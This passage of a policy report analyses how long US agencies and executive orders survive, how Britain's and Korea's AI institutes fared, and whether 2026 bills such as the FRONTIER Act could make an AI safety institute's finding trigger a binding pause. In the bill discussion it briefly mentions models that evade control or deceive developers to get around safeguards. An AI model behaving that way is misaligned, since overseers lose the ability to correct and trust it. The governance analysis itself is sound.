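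Fixed terms also helped agencies last, but this was the weakest of Lewis's results on agency design. He cites Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast's finding that presidents typically needed only about two years of appointments to win control of the National Labor Relations Board. Lewis's data also predate *Trump v. Slaughter*, so a commission created today with fixed terms would have less protection than the ones he studied.

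### Changes of party

Politics affected survival about as much as legal origin did. Lewis estimated that an agency's yearly risk of being shut down rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. It was highest for agencies created while one party held both and still open when the other party held both. Lewis estimated that the risk in that case rose by 236%, more than tripling.

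Like the institute, the Bureau of Agricultural Economics was a research office inside a cabinet department. Its forecasts of cotton prices annoyed members of Congress, and its community survey in Mississippi angered Southern conservatives because it touched on race. Soon after Eisenhower took office, his agriculture secretary closed the bureau and gave its functions to two other services. The government continued to do agricultural research after the closure.

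Later British evidence on changes of party is mixed. In October 2010 a new coalition government announced that it would abolish or merge many public bodies. O'Leary (2015) found that a body's age affected whether ministers chose it for abolition or merger, but that political turnover had no significant effect. Between 1989 and 2012, however, ministers tended to close executive agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk of closure.

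### Age

Carpenter and Lewis expected an agency's risk of being closed to rise and then fall as it ages. Political scientists had previously assumed that agencies are most vulnerable when new and become steadily safer as they gain allies. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians learn about an agency only from occasional failures or acts of disobedience. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, they wait for more evidence. Bad agencies therefore survive their first years and close once failures have accumulated, and the agencies that remain are mostly safe.

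To test this, Carpenter and Lewis followed 398 agencies, excluding those meant to be temporary. Of these, 227 had ended by 1997, and the median lifetime was 12 years. The risk of an agency ending did start low, rise and then decline. They put the peak at five years in their abstract and at twelve in their conclusion, and their models support anything in between. They also found that agencies were safer when the federal deficit was large, since closing an agency often costs more in the short run than keeping it open. This contradicts the idea that governments close agencies to save money.

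The institute will turn five in November 2028, about ten weeks before the next presidential inauguration. If the lower estimate of when the risk of termination peaks is right, the institute will be at greatest risk around the time the presidency changes hands.

### Whether 12% was a fair assumption

Lewis's 3.9% is an average over every kind of agency and political situation, but it gives a rough figure for a body like the institute after some adjustments. About half of the agency-years in these data belong to statutory agencies, which had about half the risk of the others, so the average for agencies without a statute must have been about 5%. In 2025 and 2026 the institute also faced a president from the other party, which controlled both chambers of Congress. Applying Lewis's estimates for those two conditions raises the figure to nearly 10%.

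The table uses the earlier threshold, under which a developer joins a pause only if the trigger has at least a 0.75 chance of holding throughout.

| Basis for the estimate | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting four years | Longest acceptable pause, in whole years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman's organisations from 1923 | 0.3% | 0.99 | More than 80 |
| All agencies in Lewis's data | 3.9% | 0.85 | 7 |
| Agencies without a statute | About 5% | 0.81 | 5 |
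| No statute, opposing president with a friendly Congress | About 10% | 0.66 | 2 |
| The earlier illustration | 12% | 0.60 | 2 |

So 12% was too pessimistic for an average agency without a statute, but close to the historical record for agencies in the institute's political position. The limit on the pause is still two years.

These estimates assume that the risk factors multiply and do not overlap, and the last step combines figures from slightly different samples. The difference between 5% and 10% is more reliable than either number. It supports the earlier point that a developer should consider the political calendar first, and then the length of a pause.

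### What the counts leave out

The 12% in the illustration was the risk that a trigger body would lose its mandate, but the historical figures count only the end of the body itself. Lewis's data would count an agency as surviving even if its officials stopped doing their main task. Carpenter and Lewis considered this problem and set it aside, arguing that governments rarely hollow out an agency without closing it and that deep budget cuts usually come before a formal closure. Freeman and Jacobs, who wrote about structural deregulation much later, would expect hollowing-out to be common. Either way, the true risk to a mandate must be higher than the table shows. Lutnick rewrote the institute's mission within three years of its founding, though one case cannot establish a rate.

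These studies would probably have excluded the institute. Lewis left out research institutions, advisory bodies and offices too small to be listed in the government manual. His rough measure of size, whether an agency had its own budget line, made no clear difference to how long agencies lasted, although small offices should be easier to close.

A trigger body would also fit poorly in any of these groups. It is probably most like a regulatory agency. Such agencies impose costs on companies yet last unusually long. In his 2004 article, Lewis gives them a 48% chance of surviving fifty years, against 25% for other agencies. This is mildly encouraging, because it shows that powerful companies do not usually get rid of the agencies that constrain them. But regulators deal with their industries every day and build support among firms that benefit from the rules, which a rarely used trigger body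 could not do.

### How long executive orders last

How long an order lasts is a separate question from how long a body lasts, since Biden's AI order ended before the institute did. Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) applied survival analysis to orders issued between 1937 and 2013. Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive action that lasts* (2024) extended Thrower's data to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders. It found that 74% of the non-ceremonial orders had never been revoked. An order had an 11% chance of being revoked during the next presidential term, and that chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party.

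These figures make orders look safer than they are. Many old orders remain in force only because nobody has bothered to revoke them. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once that the White House described as obsolete or inactive. Biden's AI order was prominent and disputed, and Trump had promised to repeal it, so its chance of lasting was always well below average.

To understand why some orders last even when the next president dislikes them, Lowande and Poznansky separated orders that directly move, release or assign government property or staff from orders that set rules for the future. Presidents had revoked 21% of the first group and 30% of the second. A president gains little by revoking an order to sell land after the land has been sold, or an order to declassify documents after they have become public.

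A later president could close the institute, which would stop it from keeping a promise to publish more findings, but could not take back what it had already published. The designers of a pause could therefore ask the institute to do as much as possible at the start, including publishing its tests, limits and scoring rules before any developer joins. If the institute later closed, a private evaluator or a foreign institute could still run the same tests.

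An executive action can also last by strengthening its own supporters. *Persistent unilateral action*, a theoretical paper, argues that a president's order can start a feedback loop in which a weak interest group gains power and opposition to the policy softens. The institute's testing may already be building support this way, since it gives evaluators work and developers a reason to defend the office. It is harder to see which group a long pause would strengthen, apart from companies that are behind and want time to catch up.

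### Britain's institute under two governments

Britain is the closest foreign comparison, because its institute also began without a statute and later came under a government led by the other main party. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million in initial funding. That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute as its permanent successor. He made it part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which he had created nine months earlier, also without an act of Parliament. The government said the institute would test models and do research but would not regulate. It also promised to maintain the institute's 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

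Labour won the election of July 2024, eight months after the launch, and kept the institute. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor whom the Conservatives had chosen to chair the taskforce, stayed on as the institute's chair. Labour was willing to cancel other Conservative promises on AI. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the previous government had never budgeted for them. It revived the Edinburgh project the following year.

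Labour's manifesto had also proposed binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill, and the institute was still a directorate of Kyle's former department. Like its American counterpart, it needed companies' consent to access unreleased models.

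On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute, almost four months before Lutnick dropped "safety" from the American institute's name. Kyle said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He added a team to study, with the Home Office, the use of AI in crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and it did continue one important part of that work, studying whether people could lose control of AI systems. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund, with foreign and private partners, for research on keeping AI systems under control.

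So the British institute and its function both survived, and only peripheral parts of its mandate changed. British ministers kept work on loss of control, the part most relevant to a pause, in the official programme, while Lutnick left it out of his list. The British institute has also had steadier funding. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, consistent with the $80 million to $90 million implied by the American press comparisons.

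This is good evidence that an AI institute can survive a change of governing party without a statute, but weaker evidence about whether a statute would have helped. As Moe and Caldwell argued, a statute is little obstacle to a government with a parliamentary majority. Both parties also wanted the institute, and its findings cost British companies little because most of the leading developers are American. (Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned.) Labour never had to decide whether to keep an institute that was about to halt a large British employer's work.

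Kyle's plan to make the institute more independent might not have made it last longer either. O'Leary found that in the 2010 cull, ministers were five times as likely to choose advisory arm's-length bodies for abolition or merger as other types. Many of those bodies were small committees, unlike the institute. But a separate advisory body may have no minister who can claim credit for its work, whereas an office inside a department has at least one. The purpose of the reform would also matter. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) distinguish ending an agency from ending the policy it carries out, and a government could do either to an independent institute.

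The British institute could be a useful backup for the American one. Suppose that a developer trusted either institute to make the finding, that the American one had a 0.66 chance of lasting four years, and that the British one had the 0.81 chance in the table for American agencies without a statute. If their risks were independent, the chance that at least one would last is

1 − (0.34 × 0.19) ≈ 0.94.

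That is well above the 0.75 threshold. But the British figure is borrowed, and the risks are not really independent, because the two institutes share methods and an American president could pressure both the British government and the companies. Developers would also have to agree in advance on what to do if the institutes disagreed.

Canada and Japan are weaker tests because the same party has stayed in power in each country. Canada's institute opened in November 2024 under Justin Trudeau and continued under Mark Carney, a fellow Liberal who became prime minister in March 2025. Japan has changed prime minister twice since its institute opened in February 2024, each time within the Liberal Democratic Party.

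### South Korea's institute and its statute

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024, inside a government-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December, while Yoon was suspended, the Assembly passed a framework law on AI with 260 of 264 votes. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung, from the rival Democratic Party, won the presidential election in June. The AI law took effect on 22 January 2026.

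Lee kept the institute, but in September 2025 he replaced Yoon's main advisory committee on AI, which rested on a presidential decree, with a strategy committee of his own. This difference is weak evidence that a statute protects a body and a decree does not, because the institute survived the change of president seven months before its statute took effect. Lee's party had also held a majority in the Assembly that passed the law, so he had little reason to attack an institute his own colleagues had voted for. Broad support in the legislature seems to explain the institute's survival better than legal protection does.

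Korea's law does not require the science minister to keep the country's AI safety institute open. Article 12 provides that the minister "may" operate such an institute, and lists tasks such as analysing risks and developing evaluation methods. If Congress copied this wording, a commerce secretary could close the American institute without breaking the law.

The duties on companies are firmer. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold Biden's order used for most models, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the minister. If a developer breaks these rules, the minister can order it to stop or correct the violation. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. The institute can advise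 on all of this, but only the minister can issue an order, and no article of the law makes a finding by the institute trigger one.

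## Whether the proposed laws would make a pause commitment binding

In 2026 members of Congress proposed several laws that would give the institute a stronger legal basis than Korea's institute has, or let officials stop a dangerous model. Congress had enacted none of them by early December. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, probably starting from the existing text.

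Some of the main proposals would establish the institute in law for a few years but give it no power to stop a developer. Others would let the Commerce Secretary or the Department of Homeland Security stop a model, but the institute's findings would not trigger a halt.

### Writing the institute into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved in June, has advanced furthest of the bills to codify the institute. Under the bill's 16 June text, the Commerce Secretary "shall establish" a Center for AI Security and Innovation in NIST, which would be the institute's fourth name. If the bill became law, the secretary could therefore not close the institute, or move it out of NIST, without a new law. The equivalent provision in Korea's law uses "may" instead of "shall".

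The bill protects little else that a pause would need. The secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term. Developers submit models for testing voluntarily. The director "may" publish an evaluation, under the heading "Optional publication", so even under the bill, officials could still have told the institute in June to stop publishing. Another clause denies the director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

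The bill also prohibits any level of government from using information from a developer "to regulate an activity" related to that information. This would reassure developers who fear that giving the institute access to their models will produce evidence against them. But if Congress later required companies to stop above a certain limit, officials might be unable to use the institute's test data to enforce it unless the new law made an exception. The clause should not affect a voluntary pause, because the developer stops to keep its own promise.

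The bill would do more to increase the institute's influence. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council, though nobody would have to follow the assessments.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, is much broader, at 269 pages according to Roll Call. It would establish the institute under the name it had at the time, again with a director whom the secretary appoints. It would also impose duties on developers and have the institute license private auditors to check them.

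The institute's statute would expire after five years under the AI Security and Innovation Act and after three under the draft, which also ends developers' duties after three years. If Congress had passed the draft in March 2027, the institute would lose its statute in March 2030, about 14 months into the next presidency. The difficulty of passing a law would then work against the institute, because a hostile president could wait for the statute to expire and veto its renewal.

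The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would also formally establish the institute at NIST. Senator Todd Young's announcement mentions prize competitions and testing facilities shared with national laboratories, but no compulsory testing or power to halt a model.

### Authorized sums and available money

The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for three years. Neither would appropriate the money. Congress has been appropriating $10 million a year and could lawfully continue to do so under the draft, which would give the institute a tenth of the authorized amount.

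The draft includes one source of money that avoids the annual vote. The director could charge fees to the licensed auditors and to large developers, and spend them "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation". The fees could not exceed the institute's costs. If the institute had already collected a year's fees, a president would find it harder to cut off its money. However, the director "may" charge fees but does not have to, so a new director could move to lower them. That would take time, because it would require a formal rule change with public notice and comment.

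### Private verifiers and what developers must do with their findings

The draft calls its private auditors independent verification organisations. The institute would license them after finding that they were independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for assessing frontier models. Every large frontier developer would have to hire one. The draft defines a large frontier developer as a company that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

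The verifier would report at least twice a year and have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would check whether the developer was following its own published safety framework. It would also judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the draft defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This test is an awkward trigger for a pause because a very dangerous model could pass if it were also very useful, and two honest verifiers could weigh the benefits differently.

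If a verifier discovered that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, perhaps because a model had gained a new ability, the verifier would have seven days to tell the institute. The developer would have another seven days to say what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. Within 21 days of the verifier's report, the developer would have to tell the verifier what corrective actions, "if any", it had taken.

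The developer must respond to a finding but need not fix the problem. The institute's rules might go further, because the draft requires the director to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but it is unclear whether this refers to a developer's failings or a verifier's. The fines in the same part of the draft apply to developers that fail to hire a verifier, refuse access, neglect their reports and records, or misstate the facts, but not to developers that ignore a recommendation.

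Rivals might not even learn of the finding, because the institute would publish only summaries that combine the results of many audits, and the Freedom of Information Act would not apply to the individual reports. Developers that wanted to pause together would have to agree to publish their verifiers' findings themselves.

The proposed laws could also make a verifier's findings binding. The draft requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework. A developer could promise in its framework to stop training whenever its verifier reports that a model has passed a stated limit. The developer would then be legally required to stop, and could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, could also ask a court to order compliance. The verifier, whose report would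 trigger the pause, would be a private organisation that no president could dismiss.

The developer can rewrite its promise, as under California's SB 53, and has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. It could therefore delete the promise on the day the verifier reports, resume training and publish its reasons a month later. Congress could prevent this by requiring several months' notice before a change that weakens a framework takes effect.

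The fine may also be too small to deter a developer. One that trained through a 90-day pause would owe at most $90 million for a single continuing violation. The FRONTIER Act, a later bill from the same sponsors, reserves its top tier for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. That minimum averages about $830 million every 90 days, so the fine would add roughly 11% to the AI spending of a company that only just qualified. A company with a lead to defend might well pay the fine and keep training, but a court order would be harder to ignore.

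Developers would choose their own verifiers, and so might look for lenient ones. To discourage this, the draft would require the institute to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fell short of acceptable risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give verifiers more reason to report problems, because a verifier would keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

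The draft would remove another way of enforcing a promise by barring states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. During that time, a developer that had written a pause into its framework under SB 53 would have to rely on the federal duty instead.

### Powers to stop a model

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, seven weeks after releasing the June draft. The act supplies legislative text for one part of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would also let the Commerce Secretary "suspend or restrict" a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's release or internal use. The June draft did not include this power.

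The secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

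A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met those conditions or the risk passed. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

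Anthropic had none of this when the Commerce Department used export controls against its models in June. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still try to act on other grounds, such as the risk of foreign espionage.

These orders would be a poor substitute for a joint pause. Each would stop one developer's work on a model while its rivals continued, so an industry-wide halt would require separate findings against every company. The threshold for an order is also high. Developers would have to report a loss of control, or a model that deceived them to get around their safeguards, but neither would justify an order unless it created an imminent risk on the required scale. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes the problem: "We can see a lot, but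 still only act on large events". A gradual decline in people's ability to monitor AI, the concern behind Pachocki's common limits, would probably never meet the threshold.

A long halt would be fragile because it would need repeated renewals. To stop a model for a year, the secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, which means four written findings after the provisional one. If officials had an 80% chance of making each finding when the evidence called for it, as in the earlier example, the halt would have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of lasting the full year.

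The sponsors' summary gives the institute no role. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the verifiers and write the rules. The June draft had given the licensing job to the institute. The same sponsors reassigned it within two months, which suggests that even the institute's supporters in Congress do not think such powers naturally belong there.

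The bill would let the under secretary raise the 10²⁶ threshold for computing power, but nothing in the provision on updating the threshold allows lowering it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would make the Department of Homeland Security the decision-maker instead. House members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and the department could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. According to 5 Calls' campaign page *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, developers would also have to submit systems for testing before deployment.

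Accounts of the bill differ on when the department could act. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), refers to systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". But Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes orders that follow when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm", with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying them. The bill would allow a pause as a precaution only if the first description is correct.

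Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is a separate bill with a similar purpose. It would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. A working switch would make a pause technically possible, but developers would still need to know who could order its use and when.

Senator Mark Warner has focused on government access to models. His Secure AI Development Act would create an AI Risk Board based in NIST and require developers to give the NSA their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the minimum fine for refusing at $100,000 a day. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that developers would not need approval to release a model or have to fix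 problems the tests revealed. Developers could therefore no longer end the government's access by withdrawing, but they could still release a model that tested badly.

Senate negotiators considered going further. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

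### The objections

Kennedy and Warner both tried to pass bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Two Republicans objected. Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill on 16 September, and Ted Cruz blocked Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a different bill from the one on NSA access, on 29 September. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner intends to try again. Neither bill reached a vote, so these failures do not show that most senators opposed them. But Stanciuc (2026) had already reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected no movement on Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or a safety bill from Josh Hawley.

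Paul objected that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. Bolt (2026) agreed with him in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. The objection is strongest against permanent technical requirements, which can become outdated and may be expensive for small developers. It is weaker against a 90-day order that officials must justify with evidence about a particular model. Waiting is also risky if models improve faster than legislators learn, and Paul did not say when Congress would know enough to act.

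Amodei partly accepts the objection that an American halt would give Chinese developers time to catch up. In the institute's July assessment, the leading Chinese open model was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by a final one would last up to 135 days, or about four and a half months, which is longer than the hacking gap and shorter than the overall gap. But the order would apply to one company, and other American developers could keep working. The objection is therefore much stronger against an industry-wide pause or a series of renewals than against a single order.

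Opponents also fear that officials will make mistakes or abuse the power. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the concern that a shutdown could disrupt businesses that depend on a model. A hospital or bank that had built its systems on the model would be harmed along with the developer, even if the government's evidence later proved wrong. The FRONTIER Act's safeguards against mistakes and abuse are the hearing, the burden of proof and the right to go to court. But the secretary could skip advance notice in an urgent case, and a developer might win only after its customers had moved to a competitor.

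Those safeguards also do little about the opposite abuse, in which a secretary refuses to act against a politically favoured company. The bill only "authorizes" the secretary to issue an order, and a verifier's warning only requires the secretary to consider one.

### The proposals compared

The table compares how far the proposals provide what a trigger body would need. The entries for the Future of AI Innovation Act, the FRONTIER Act and the last three bills come mainly from sponsors' summaries and press accounts. Where an entry says "none reported", the bill may still contain a provision that those sources don't mention.

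| Proposal | Body established by law | Term or removal protection for its head | Money for several years | Compulsory access | Publication of findings | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The institute, for 5 years | None | $20 million a year authorized, none appropriated | None | Optional | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | The institute, for 3 years | None | $100 million a year authorized, none appropriated, plus fees | For licensed verifiers | Combined results only | None |
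| Future of AI Innovation Act | The institute | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | New under secretary's post | None reported | None reported | For licensed verifiers | Redacted audit reports | Commerce Secretary |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | AI Risk Board in NIST | None reported | None reported | For the NSA | None reported | None |
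| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | Developers must install a switch |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | None reported | None reported | None reported | Testing before deployment | None reported | Department of Homeland Security |

No proposal is known to protect the head of the institute, or of any other body, from dismissal. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, such protection would probably fail in court anyway if the official could stop a company's work.

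### A hostile government on the first day

Suppose every frontier developer has promised to stop training when the institute reports that a model has passed an agreed limit. The institute makes that report on 19 January 2029, and a president who opposes pauses takes office the next day. Under current law, a new or acting commerce secretary could withdraw the report, replace the director or close the institute that afternoon, and nobody would have a realistic legal claim to stop it.

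The next table repeats the test for each proposal, assuming that Congress has passed it, that it is still in force, and that on 19 January officials used any power to halt that it gives them.

| Proposal | What the new government could undo at once | What would need a new law | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The director's appointment, publication and, in practice, the finding | Closing the institute or moving it out of NIST | Probably nobody over the pause |
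| Great American AI Act draft | The director's appointment, the institute's finding and federal enforcement | Ending the audits or the duty to follow a published framework | Federal and participating state attorneys general, against a developer that breaks its framework |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Probably the director's appointment and the finding | Closing the institute | Probably nobody over the pause |
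| FRONTIER Act | The emergency order | Ending the audits, the framework duty or the emergency power | The halted developer, against the order, and attorneys general over frameworks |
| Secure AI Development Act | Any official response to the NSA's tests | Ending the NSA's access | Probably nobody over the pause |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Any government request to use the switch | Ending the duty to install one | Probably nobody over the pause |
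| AI Kill Switch Act | The shutdown order | Ending the duty to maintain shutdown controls | Probably the halted developer, against the order |

Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the institute would still exist on 20 January, but a new director could announce that the previous day's test was unreliable and decline to publish another. The director could also change the definition of a "covered frontier system", which the bill lets the director update at will, so that it excluded the model. A court might order the secretary to appoint a director if the post stayed empty past the deadline, but it could not order the institute to make a finding that no law requires.

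The draft would make a pause commitment more binding if developers had written the pause into their frameworks and specified that a private verifier's report would trigger it. The new president could not withdraw that report. A new director could try to revoke the verifier's licence, but would have to identify a failing, and the verifier could challenge the decision in court. If a developer resumed training without first changing its framework, state attorneys general who had joined the scheme could sue even if the federal government refused to.

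A hostile federal attorney general could block state cases. Under the draft, states may not sue over a violation while a federal case about it is under way, and a federal case suspends any state case already started. The states could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. The attorney general could therefore file a weak case against the developer and prolong it, or perhaps settle it cheaply. Letting state cases proceed alongside a federal one would close this gap, though developers would complain of having to defend the same conduct twice.

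The developers' right to amend their frameworks is a greater danger to the pause. Some developers would have stopped reluctantly, and a new president friendly to them would encourage them to resume. Once one developer had lawfully deleted its promise, the others would have little reason to keep theirs.

The FRONTIER Act could stop an unwilling developer, whereas the draft could do so only if the developer had first made a promise. But a new government could end the Act's orders even more easily. The secretary must lift an order once the risk has passed, and a new secretary could declare on their first day in office that it had. A developer subject to an order could go to court to end it. The summary describes no similar route for anyone who wants the order to continue, such as a rival that had stopped because it expected everyone else to. That rival could try to sue under general administrative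 law, but a provisional order would probably expire before the case ended.

The order would lapse within 45 or 90 days unless someone made a fresh finding. This protects developers from an indefinite halt, but it also means that a new secretary in a hostile government could let the halt expire without taking the political risk of lifting the order.
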